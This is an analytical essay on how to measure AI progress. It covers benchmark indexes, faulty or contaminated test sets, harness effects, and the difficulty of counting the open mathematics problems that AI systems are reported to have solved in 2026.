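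Globaia also reports the rates of improvement behind METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. With other companies' models included, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one drops from 1.9 to 1.4. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because Anthropic added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks and its data overlaps too little with the public data.

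In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd regards an upward curve in benchmark results as the clearest possible sign of acceleration. He checks it against revenue, computing prices and researchers' productivity, which he finds ambiguous. For instance, the industry's revenue growth sped up because of Anthropic, and may slow now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

The index can also help explain where progress comes from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models that Meta trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power, and estimates that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total yearly gain. This is equivalent to the computing power needed to reach a given ability falling by a factor of six each year. The plausible range for that factor is wide, from 1 to 50, because the estimate rests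 on three families of four models each.

### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

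In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections make little difference to the starting score, since two or three correct answers out of 43 would still be only 5% to 7%. They matter much more for high scores, because if even one answer in ten had remained wrong, no model could have scored much above 90% by getting the mathematics right. Scores would then have levelled off because of errors in the benchmark, and this could have looked like a limit on what models can do.

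The rise from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 in fourteen months is compatible with steady progress on the ECI. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the best ECI score would have risen by about 16 points over the same period. If the Tier 4 problems are similar in difficulty, models would fail nearly all of them for a while, then solve most of them within about a year of ordinary progress.

Charts can also mix up versions and tiers of a benchmark. Globaia's chart for 10 November 2026 shows a best FrontierMath score of 52%, two months after a model had solved almost all of the hardest tier. The chart probably uses the original problems, but a reader who saw only the benchmark's name would conclude that AI still failed nearly half of the problems.

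### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

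OpenAI audited only the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If the tests for those problems rejected every solution from a model that had never seen the answers, and all the other tests were sound, that model could score at most about 84%. The best score in Globaia's chart is 83%. This may be a coincidence, since a correct solution can sometimes pass a faulty test, but it shows why a flat line at 83% would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

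Contamination distorts a benchmark's scores more when some of its tests are faulty. A faulty test may require a detail that the problem never mentions, such as the exact name of a function. A model that has seen the original solution can reproduce that detail, while a programmer working only from the problem can't guess it. Among the highest-scoring models, remembering answers becomes one of the few ways to gain points, so their ranking may reflect memory more than skill. Combining benchmarks reduces the damage from one bad test, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the index still overrates models whose developers train hard for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind the leading closed ones than the index shows.

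### One model with two scores

The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one made for OpenAI's models, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

The difference is that OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between the many calls the harness makes during a game, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. This matters a great deal in a game where the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds an almost all-or-nothing pattern among leading models, which generally need about as many moves as people do once they understand how a game works. A model that repeatedly loses its earlier reasoning may never reach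 that understanding.

The right score to use depends on the question. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the standard harness, so that differences in scores come from the models. A company deciding whether to buy access to Astra may care more about the 99.9%, because it can use the model with its memory intact. A trend line should use the same harness throughout. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A line from there to 99.9% would count the gain from OpenAI's adapter as model progress, while ignoring whatever a harness made for Claude might have added to its score in March.

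### What the tasks stand for

A benchmark can have correct answers, clean data and a fair harness and still measure something narrower than its name suggests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) makes this criticism of benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities. It defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that researchers treat as representing a task or a set of abilities, and adopt as a shared way of comparing methods. The link between a particular dataset and the ability it is meant to represent is an interpretation that researchers agree on, often without testing it.

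Their history of benchmarking begins with engineers using benchmarks to choose between computers, and later between algorithms for practical jobs. For that purpose, a benchmark only had to resemble the job. Researchers then used benchmarks to try to measure general intelligence, a much older ambition, but no finite set of examples can represent general intelligence the way a benchmark can represent a particular job. A high score on a large collection of labelled photographs shows that a system can label similar photographs, but doesn't test the broader claim that it has "visual understanding".

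The ECI is open to the same objection, since Epoch AI describes it as a scale of "general capability". It now combines 41 benchmarks, which evens out the peculiarities of each one. But averaging can't remove a bias that most of them share, and the researchers think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. For Google's Gemini models, the pattern was partly reversed. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness", explained much of the remaining variation. Models that scored high on it were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

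The index is still useful despite these limitations. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predicted scores explained 81% of the variation in the actual ones. Models that do well on some benchmarks therefore tend to do well on others, which is general ability in the statistical sense. This doesn't establish whether that ability extends to work that nobody has turned into a benchmark, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal figures is a reason for caution.

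### Why rankings can outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of this criticism but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* explains that, according to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away. Instead, they put it on the internet and spent years competing for better scores on it. In theory, this should have made the results worthless, but the field made real progress by following them.

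Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly used benchmarks to find out which of two models was better, and that rankings are much more stable than scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, using its creators' method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt then built ImageNot, a collection about as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. The main types of model, retrained on ImageNot, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the sizes of their improvements were strongly correlated across the two collections.

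*The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) discusses wrong labels, which can distort models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose 10% of the answers in the key to a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, because it gains a point whenever its own mistake matches one in the key, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 74%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8, but the better model still ranks higher. With few questions, chance could reverse the order, so writing more questions can be better than checking each answer repeatedly.

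The argument depends on the errors affecting all models alike. On SWE-bench Verified they don't, because a model that has memorized the original solutions passes faulty tests that other models fail. Language models are also harder to compare in general than ImageNet models, which were all trained on the same photographs. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt found that some families of language models seemed superior largely because their developers had trained them more on the kind of task in the benchmark. Such training is legitimate and involves no leaked answers, but it can change the ranking. They propose training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. This brings language models closer to ImageNet's conditions, although outsiders often can't do it with closed models.

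A broad index is a better sample of what AI can do than a narrow one, but its rankings are less stable. Guanhua Zhang and Hardt compared a benchmark with many tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, could alter the overall ranking.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* helps apply these findings by distinguishing two uses of benchmarks. A developer checking whether a change has improved a model uses a benchmark as a compass, so it only has to show correctly whether the model got better or worse. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that AI companies regularly run benchmarks for this purpose during development because they are relatively quick and cheap. A regulator deciding whether a model is good enough for hospitals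 uses the benchmark as a certificate, so the score itself has to be accurate and the tasks have to represent hospital work.

Hardt's evidence on rankings supports the claim that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but a claim that progress is accelerating depends on the size of the gaps between models. ImageNot gives some reason to trust those gaps too, at least for image models trained on equal terms. Developers prepare language models for benchmarks to different and changing degrees, so it is much safer to claim that these models are better than last year's than that they are improving twice as fast.

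### Hard problems or ordinary questions

Benchmark builders usually look for problems that current models can't solve, to delay saturation. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested measuring progress instead with a basket of questions people actually ask. This resembles a consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy and gives little weight to rare luxuries.

The two approaches can give opposite impressions of the same models. Suppose a set of ordinary questions has a difficulty of 0, a set of hard problems has a difficulty of 4, and a model's ability rises from 3 to 5.

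| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Hard problems | 27% | 73% | 46 points |

A mathematician would describe the new model as a breakthrough, while most users would hardly notice it. This can happen even if the hard benchmark is sound and the users are imaginative. But the error rate on ordinary questions falls from 4.7% to 0.7%, so a business that has to correct every wrong answer would have about a seventh as many to correct.

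Hard problems are useful for measuring progress because they give warning of important abilities that few people use. An average over ordinary questions would give almost no weight to a model's ability to find serious weaknesses in software, which matters even if only one user in a million asks for it. Hard problems also show where models are heading, since what only the best models can do this year may be routine in two years. The basket of ordinary questions measures what people get from AI. A family that uses a chatbot for recipes and letters gains nothing directly from progress on FrontierMath, so a forecast of AI's effect on everyday life that relied on FrontierMath could be badly wrong.

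The basket is also hard to build. Many ordinary questions, such as how to word an apology, have no answer key, and companies hold most records of what people ask. The designer has to decide whether to weight questions by their value, since a single medical question may matter more than a thousand about films. People also ask for more as models improve. A basket fixed in 2023 would leave out the long programming jobs that people now give to agents, but if the basket changed every year, scores from different years would not be comparable. Price statisticians handle this by pricing the old and new baskets in the same period and linking the two series. The same method could work here if researchers tested some models on both baskets, which is how the ECI connects an old benchmark to a new one.

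## Counting the open problems that AI has solved

Solving an open problem adds to human knowledge, while even a perfect score on a benchmark such as FrontierMath only reproduces answers that somebody already knew. Such successes are easiest to count in mathematics, because it has long lists of open problems and strict standards of proof. The totals announced in 2026 ranged from ten problems to more than 2,600, but they were counts of different things. Anyone counting solved problems has to decide which problems were open, which solutions are correct, how much human help to allow, what is new, and whether a minor puzzle is worth as much as a famous conjecture.

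### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed at least a thousand problems and offered prizes of $25 to $10,000 for solutions, according to *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), an article in the Taiwanese science magazine 科學人. The British mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online database that marks each problem as open or solved. The problems are convenient for testing AI because there are many of them and most are short to state.

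GPT-5 found solutions in published papers to ten Erdős problems that were listed as open in Bloom's database. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that had been open for decades. Bloom explained that "open" in his database means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The search was useful because the database could now cite those papers, but none of the ten problems counts as newly solved.

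A model can also work out its own proof of a problem that people have already solved. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that one of them, number 397, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants had presumably solved it then.

Other cases are harder to classify. For problem 367, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn had an argument that depended on an unproved identity. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao then simplified the proof, and Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This combined work settled the second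 part of the problem. A few days later Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved problem 124 alone, though it had solved a weaker version of the problem. Bloom was impressed that Aristotle had needed no human help, but said the proof was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data.

| Erdős problem | What AI did | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 367 | Proved a step in a human argument | Settled only part of the problem |
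| 124 | Found and formalised a proof alone | Solved a weaker version |
| 397 | Wrote a proof | Already a contest problem in 2012 |
| 728 | Wrote a proof | Minor, and within reach of known methods |
| 90 (unit distances) | Disproved a conjecture from 1946 | None of the above |

Counting every correct AI contribution gives a total of five. Counting only solutions to the whole problem as posed reduces the total to three. Also excluding problems that people had already solved leaves two, and excluding minor problems as well leaves one. Any of these totals can be reported honestly if the counting rule is stated with it.

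Tao's public wiki sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems into categories: solutions that AI found alone, joint work with people, solutions that later turned up in the literature, literature searches, and formal versions of known proofs. Readers can then choose a category instead of relying on a total.

Bloom objects to treating the collection as a benchmark because the problems differ too much. The prizes Erdős offered differed by a factor of 400, and a model that solves 20 neglected problems may be weaker than one that solves a single famous one. The pool also gets harder as people and AI systems solve the easy problems, so a model of constant ability would solve fewer each year. With FrontierMath Erdős, which the next section covers, Epoch AI attempts to use such problems under controlled conditions.

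### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof in Lean removes most doubts about the reasoning, but somebody still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator leaves out "greater than 2", an AI can disprove the statement immediately, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. The proof checker will accept the disproof, and anyone who counts solved problems without checking the translation will list Goldbach's conjecture as settled.

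Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to *From Solvers to Research*, their survey of AI and formal proof. They sort the evidence for a research claim into six kinds. These include whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, how much people contributed and whether the result is original, none of which a proof checker can verify.

Most AI-written proofs have no complete formal version, so anyone counting solved problems has to rely on reviewers, and AI reviewers miss errors. Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. Leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checks, but OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped develop, then found an error and suggested repairs.

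Liu also reports that OSVerify found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. None of the eleven would count as solved if the rule required a correct proof on the day of release, but all of them might if the rule allowed repairs. A count of solved problems should therefore include the date when somebody last checked the proofs.

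### What three large counts contain

To study how mathematicians were using AI, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, had a language model read all 32,944 papers posted to the mathematics section of the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of these, the authors disclosed that AI had helped with the mathematics itself, for instance by constructing or formalising a proof. The papers contained 717 records of named open problems. The language model labelled 510 of them resolved, 93 partly resolved, 103 open and 11 unclear.

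The 71% figure does not show how often AI solves the open problems it tries, because people tend to write papers when they have a result, and failed attempts rarely leave a record. The labels also come from the papers' own descriptions, which neither the researchers nor the language model checked. In some papers AI may only have formalised a proof that people had found.

Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems with a "resolved" label, and several were not open in 2026:

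- Trygve Nagell proved the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem in 1948.
- Alexander Grothendieck proved his vanishing theorem in the 1950s.
- Jared Lichtman had already proved the Erdős primitive set conjecture in his doctorate.
- Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai disproved Borsuk's conjecture in 1993, so the new paper presumably settles a narrower question.

These four make up 8% of the list. The share could be lower among the other 460 records, since newer problems have had less time to be solved. Three entries on the list come from a single paper, and two papers each report disproving a version of the sum-product conjecture. The number of records is therefore not the number of papers or of distinct problems.

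At the other extreme, 36 of the 329 records with a known date concern problems posed in 2026. Some of these may have been open only because nobody had spent much time on them.

The survey is better evidence of how quickly mathematicians are taking up AI. The share of submissions that disclosed substantive help from AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Some of this rise could come from greater willingness to disclose, but it would be hard for that alone to explain a tenfold increase.

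Unlike the survey, OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives an approximate number of attempts. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts these as 372 solved problems and reports that 127 had formal proofs.

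| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 | 18% |
| A family of results | 372 | 9% |
| A family with a formal proof | 127 | 3% |

The middle figure is the most natural success rate, but a family may contain answers to several of the problems. The top figure would be right only if each manuscript answered a different problem. The bottom figure is too low if most of the informal proofs are sound, but it could be slightly too high if some formal statements are wrong.

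Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Together they make up 2.4% of the release. The true error rate could be higher, because many of the papers run to over 100 pages and reviewers had barely started. thezvi (2026), a newsletter writer, argues that the checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. In the post *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit says that some of the proofs are wrong and doubts that the Lean checks are reliable.

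Eight months earlier, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had solved four of 700 Erdős problems (0.6%) on its own. OpenAI's 9% is 16 times as high, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better models. Each company used its own problems and its own standard of success, and OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve.

The largest count of solved problems is the weakest evidence of new mathematics. Left to Solve, a website built by an engineering student, lets volunteers connect their AI agents to tens of thousands of open problems. It launched on 26 November 2026 and reported 2,616 solved by the following Monday, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. The proof checker Lean checks the proofs, but the total includes known theorems, proofs still awaiting review and solutions to misstated problems,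 all of which the site lists in separate categories. Many of the problems come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and are much less important than the famous conjectures.

To calculate a success rate for Left to Solve, we would need to know how many problems agents had tried, including those they gave up on. We can't use the size of the collection instead, because agents may have tried only a fraction of it. We also can't add the three totals to get about 3,500, because the survey and OpenAI's release both include the unit distance problem, and other problems may also appear on more than one list.

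### Failures, costs, human help and contamination

In a 2026 lecture, Tao named four shortcomings in reports of mathematics done by AI: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human help and contamination. OpenAI's releases illustrate all four.

On 1 August OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved or advanced ten major problems. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that an employee acknowledged it had failed on others. Without the number of failures, the success rate could be 50% or 1%. The October release was better in this respect because it gave a total. Publishing the failed problems as well would show the model's limits and give later models a fixed set of problems to attempt.

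OpenAI priced the tokens needed to find the August solutions at about $2,000, or $200 per result. In October, the average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning with a publicly available model. Both figures cover only successes. If each of the 4,000 October attempts had also taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family of results. Failed attempts may well have taken longer, because a model can stop once it finds a proof. The cost also varies widely between problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

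Human help is hard to measure because it takes many forms. The model solved most of the October problems from a single prompt, with no further guidance. But that prompt included a useful hint, an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". People also chose the 4,000 problems. For the August results, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. OpenAI published the agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the October problems, so outsiders can't check how the other solutions were produced.

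A model's harness can replace some human guidance. Liu found that GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human advice on the Manin constant conjecture when used through its ordinary web interface. When combined with a proving agent and OSVerify, it found a correct proof without human advice. Mathematicians had built their expertise into the agent, so a report that credits only the model would leave out their contribution.

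Contamination is possible even for an open problem, whose answer isn't in any published source, because a decisive idea could reach a model through an unpublished draft or a private conversation. Researchers raised this possibility for some of the August results. After OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If a model had used such an idea, the problem would still be newly solved, but the solution would be weaker evidence that AI can produce new ideas.

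### Could an earlier model have done it?

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid give almost 2n such pairs, and better arrangements give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), with an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an infinite family of examples with a "polynomial improvement", meaning that the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

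This result meets even a strict counting rule. Mathematicians had known the problem for 80 years, so an overlooked solution was unlikely. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the proof, and OpenAI says the model worked autonomously. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the method original enough for a top journal. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that, a week later, human researchers adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture.

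The writer Erik Hoel asks whether an earlier model could have done the same, and his question applies even to such a clear success. If so, the date of the result shows only when somebody asked the right question, and AI may have had the ability before then.

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This makes it less likely that the result depended on something special about OpenAI's model. But Mythos was among the strongest models of that spring, so its success is weak evidence of what older models could do.

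One of the August results provides more direct evidence. Astra proved that some groups are non-sofic, meaning that finite permutations can't approximate them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both released before Astra, later proved the same thing in ordinary chat sessions. The people who asked them already knew which way the answer went and that an AI could prove it. Even so, either model could plausibly have solved the problem before Astra did if someone had tried it.

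A better test would give older models the same problem, wording and computing budget as the newer model, with no internet access. Their training data would end before the solution appeared, so they could not have memorised it. Researchers would also have to include unsolved problems, because if they used only problems that a newer model had solved, they would already know that every problem in the test was solvable.

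Without such a test, we can't tell how much of a rising count comes from better models and how much from more attempts. Suppose last year's model could solve 40 of 1,000 open problems, but people tried it on only 100 chosen at random, so it solved about four. This year's model can solve those 40 and another 20, and people try it on all 1,000, so it solves the roughly 56 that are still open. The yearly count has risen by a factor of about 14, while the number of problems the model can solve has risen by half.

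In December 2025, Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would go through thousands of conjectures and solve many at once, including a few high-profile ones. OpenAI's October release did this ten months later. Because the sweep was so large, it may have included many problems that earlier models could have solved, and the jump in the count overstates the jump in ability by an unknown amount.

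### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize Problem about them is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with some quantity such as the speed growing without limit in finite time. Two AI-assisted proofs of breakdown appeared in 2026, but mathematicians do not yet treat either as a settled solution.

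OpenAI released the first in September, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. It allows an external force to act on the fluid, which makes a breakdown easier to produce. Some newspapers reported that the Millennium problem had been solved, but Liu says this was not the unforced problem. Under the prize's official description, a breakdown with a smooth external force counts if the force meets certain conditions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Critics also dispute whether OpenAI's formal statement matches its informal one, so a successful Lean check doesn't resolve the matter.

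On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a stronger result without a force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof and the numerical part was not public. The result belongs among the claimed solutions until someone independently checks it.

The case for counting the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians have long assumed. Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof, which he released as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note.

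The next day two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The translation problem was also much smaller than for Navier–Stokes, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

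Most of mathematicians' criticisms since then have been about how Alpöge released the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several of them. Andrew Granville called the release "garbled", and Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Tao expects the proof to take time to digest. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December others had cut the proof to 300,000 lines or fewer, and Fields medallists were beginning to understand it.

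The Riemann hypothesis counts as a newly solved problem because a correct solution exists and independent groups have checked it. Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions, but the joint certificate applies only to the original. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. They date from before AI could contribute to a proof.

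Whether AI solved it is less clear. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof should count as a problem solved with substantial AI help, but not as one solved autonomously.

A human rival may also have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The draft still had substantial gaps when Alpöge made his announcement. If Masullo had filled them first, Claude's achievement would have been just as difficult, but the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a problem that AI solved first.

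### Weighting problems by importance

A simple count of solved problems gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a minor question about an integer sequence. Weighting the problems can correct this, but someone has to choose the weights. If we used Erdős's prizes, one $10,000 problem would count as much as 400 problems at $25. Other scales could make a single famous theorem count for more than everything on Left to Solve combined, or for less.

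The best-known attempt to weight solved problems by importance is the claim that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which thezvi attributes to a source called Proof of Atlas. This figure seems more meaningful than 372 because it leaves out minor problems. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems included all of the top 500, and each solved problem corresponds to one family of results, the claim implies that the model solved 18% of the top 500 but only about 8% of the other 3,500, which is surprising. The gap would be wider if OpenAI had left out some of the top 500.

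Important problems may not be harder for AI than obscure ones. The important ones have larger literatures, with more methods for a model to combine, and OpenAI may have used more computing power on them. But the ranking could also explain the result. A judge who has just seen news that a problem was solved may rate it as more important than one that is still unsolved. A ranking made before the release would avoid this bias, provided that the 500 problems were distinct and clearly stated.

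AI models have also served as judges. One user asked GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank the mathematical discoveries of the past three years, and reported that 81% of the discoveries in one ranking came from OpenAI's October release. The share in Fable 5.1's top 100 was 59%. By both measures the release was important, but the 22-point difference shows how much the result depends on the judge. Both models were also ranking results that human experts had hardly begun to read.

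A problem's fame can also be a misleading measure of a result's importance. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, remains open. Giving the result the full weight of the conjecture would therefore exaggerate what it settled.

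Some advances don't solve a problem. The October release lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent can't be less than 2, and mathematicians want to know whether it equals 2. The new bound closes about a third of the gap to 2 but adds nothing to a count of solved problems. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices, square arrays of 1s and −1s with a special pattern, for the twelve sizes below 2,000 where none was known. This could count as twelve solved cases or as no solved problem, because the Hadamard conjecture covers infinitely many sizes.

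The value of a result can also change quickly. In October OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros of the zeta function from a strip of fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a person would have instantly earned a Fields Medal for this. Six weeks later Alpöge released his proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies the weaker one. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had never expected to see even the weaker result proved in his lifetime. He found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

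Someone who adds up the importance of solved problems could give full credit to both results, or treat the first as a step towards the second and count them once. Giving both full credit suits a history of AI's progress because it records what was surprising at the time, while counting them once suits a measure of how much mathematics people now know. Either way, the total depends more on the weight given to a few famous problems than on whether Left to Solve reports 2,600 solutions or 26,000.

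## Open problems as a controlled test

OpenAI gave a rough number of attempts for its October release but did not disclose the failed problems, so nobody else can test another model on the same set. For a count of solved problems to be a measurement, researchers need to choose the problems before any model tries them, give every model the same budget and tools, allow no human help during an attempt, and report the failures. Jiang and colleagues also recommend recording the exact versions of the model, the tools and the formal statement.

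*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test along these lines. It starts from the four shortcomings Tao named and adds a fifth, that people rarely try different models on the same problems, so the first model to solve one can get credit for an ability that others share. For example, two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, another of Epoch AI's collections. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own harness. Similarly, after an internal OpenAI model produced a disproof in the unit distance problem, a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already use, to reproduce it, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*

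Outsiders can't run such comparisons on a model they can't access. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who would treat OpenAI's claims that single agents solved problems from one prompt as unverified until others can replicate them.

### Checking answers that nobody knows

An open problem has no answer key, so researchers must use one of three other ways to recognise a correct solution. Each restricts what the test can include.

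| Who or what checks | What the AI submits | What the test leaves out | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | An object or a formula | Most problems that need a proof | Answers that exploit a loophole |
| A proof checker | A proof in Lean | Partial results, and arguments too costly to formalise | Mistranslated problems |
| Expert referees | An ordinary written proof | Large sets of problems | Differences in judgement |

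A program can judge proposed solutions to an open problem when they are hard to find but easy to check. One example involves Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 grids in which every digit appears once in each row and column. Nobody knows whether there are three such grids where laying any two on top of each other gives all 100 ordered pairs of digits, but a computer could check three proposed grids almost instantly.

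This is one of the 113 problems in HorizonMath, a benchmark from *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026). Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration. Some of the others require a better result than the published record. Most require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute as a decimal, and the program usually accepts a formula if it matches the first 20 digits.

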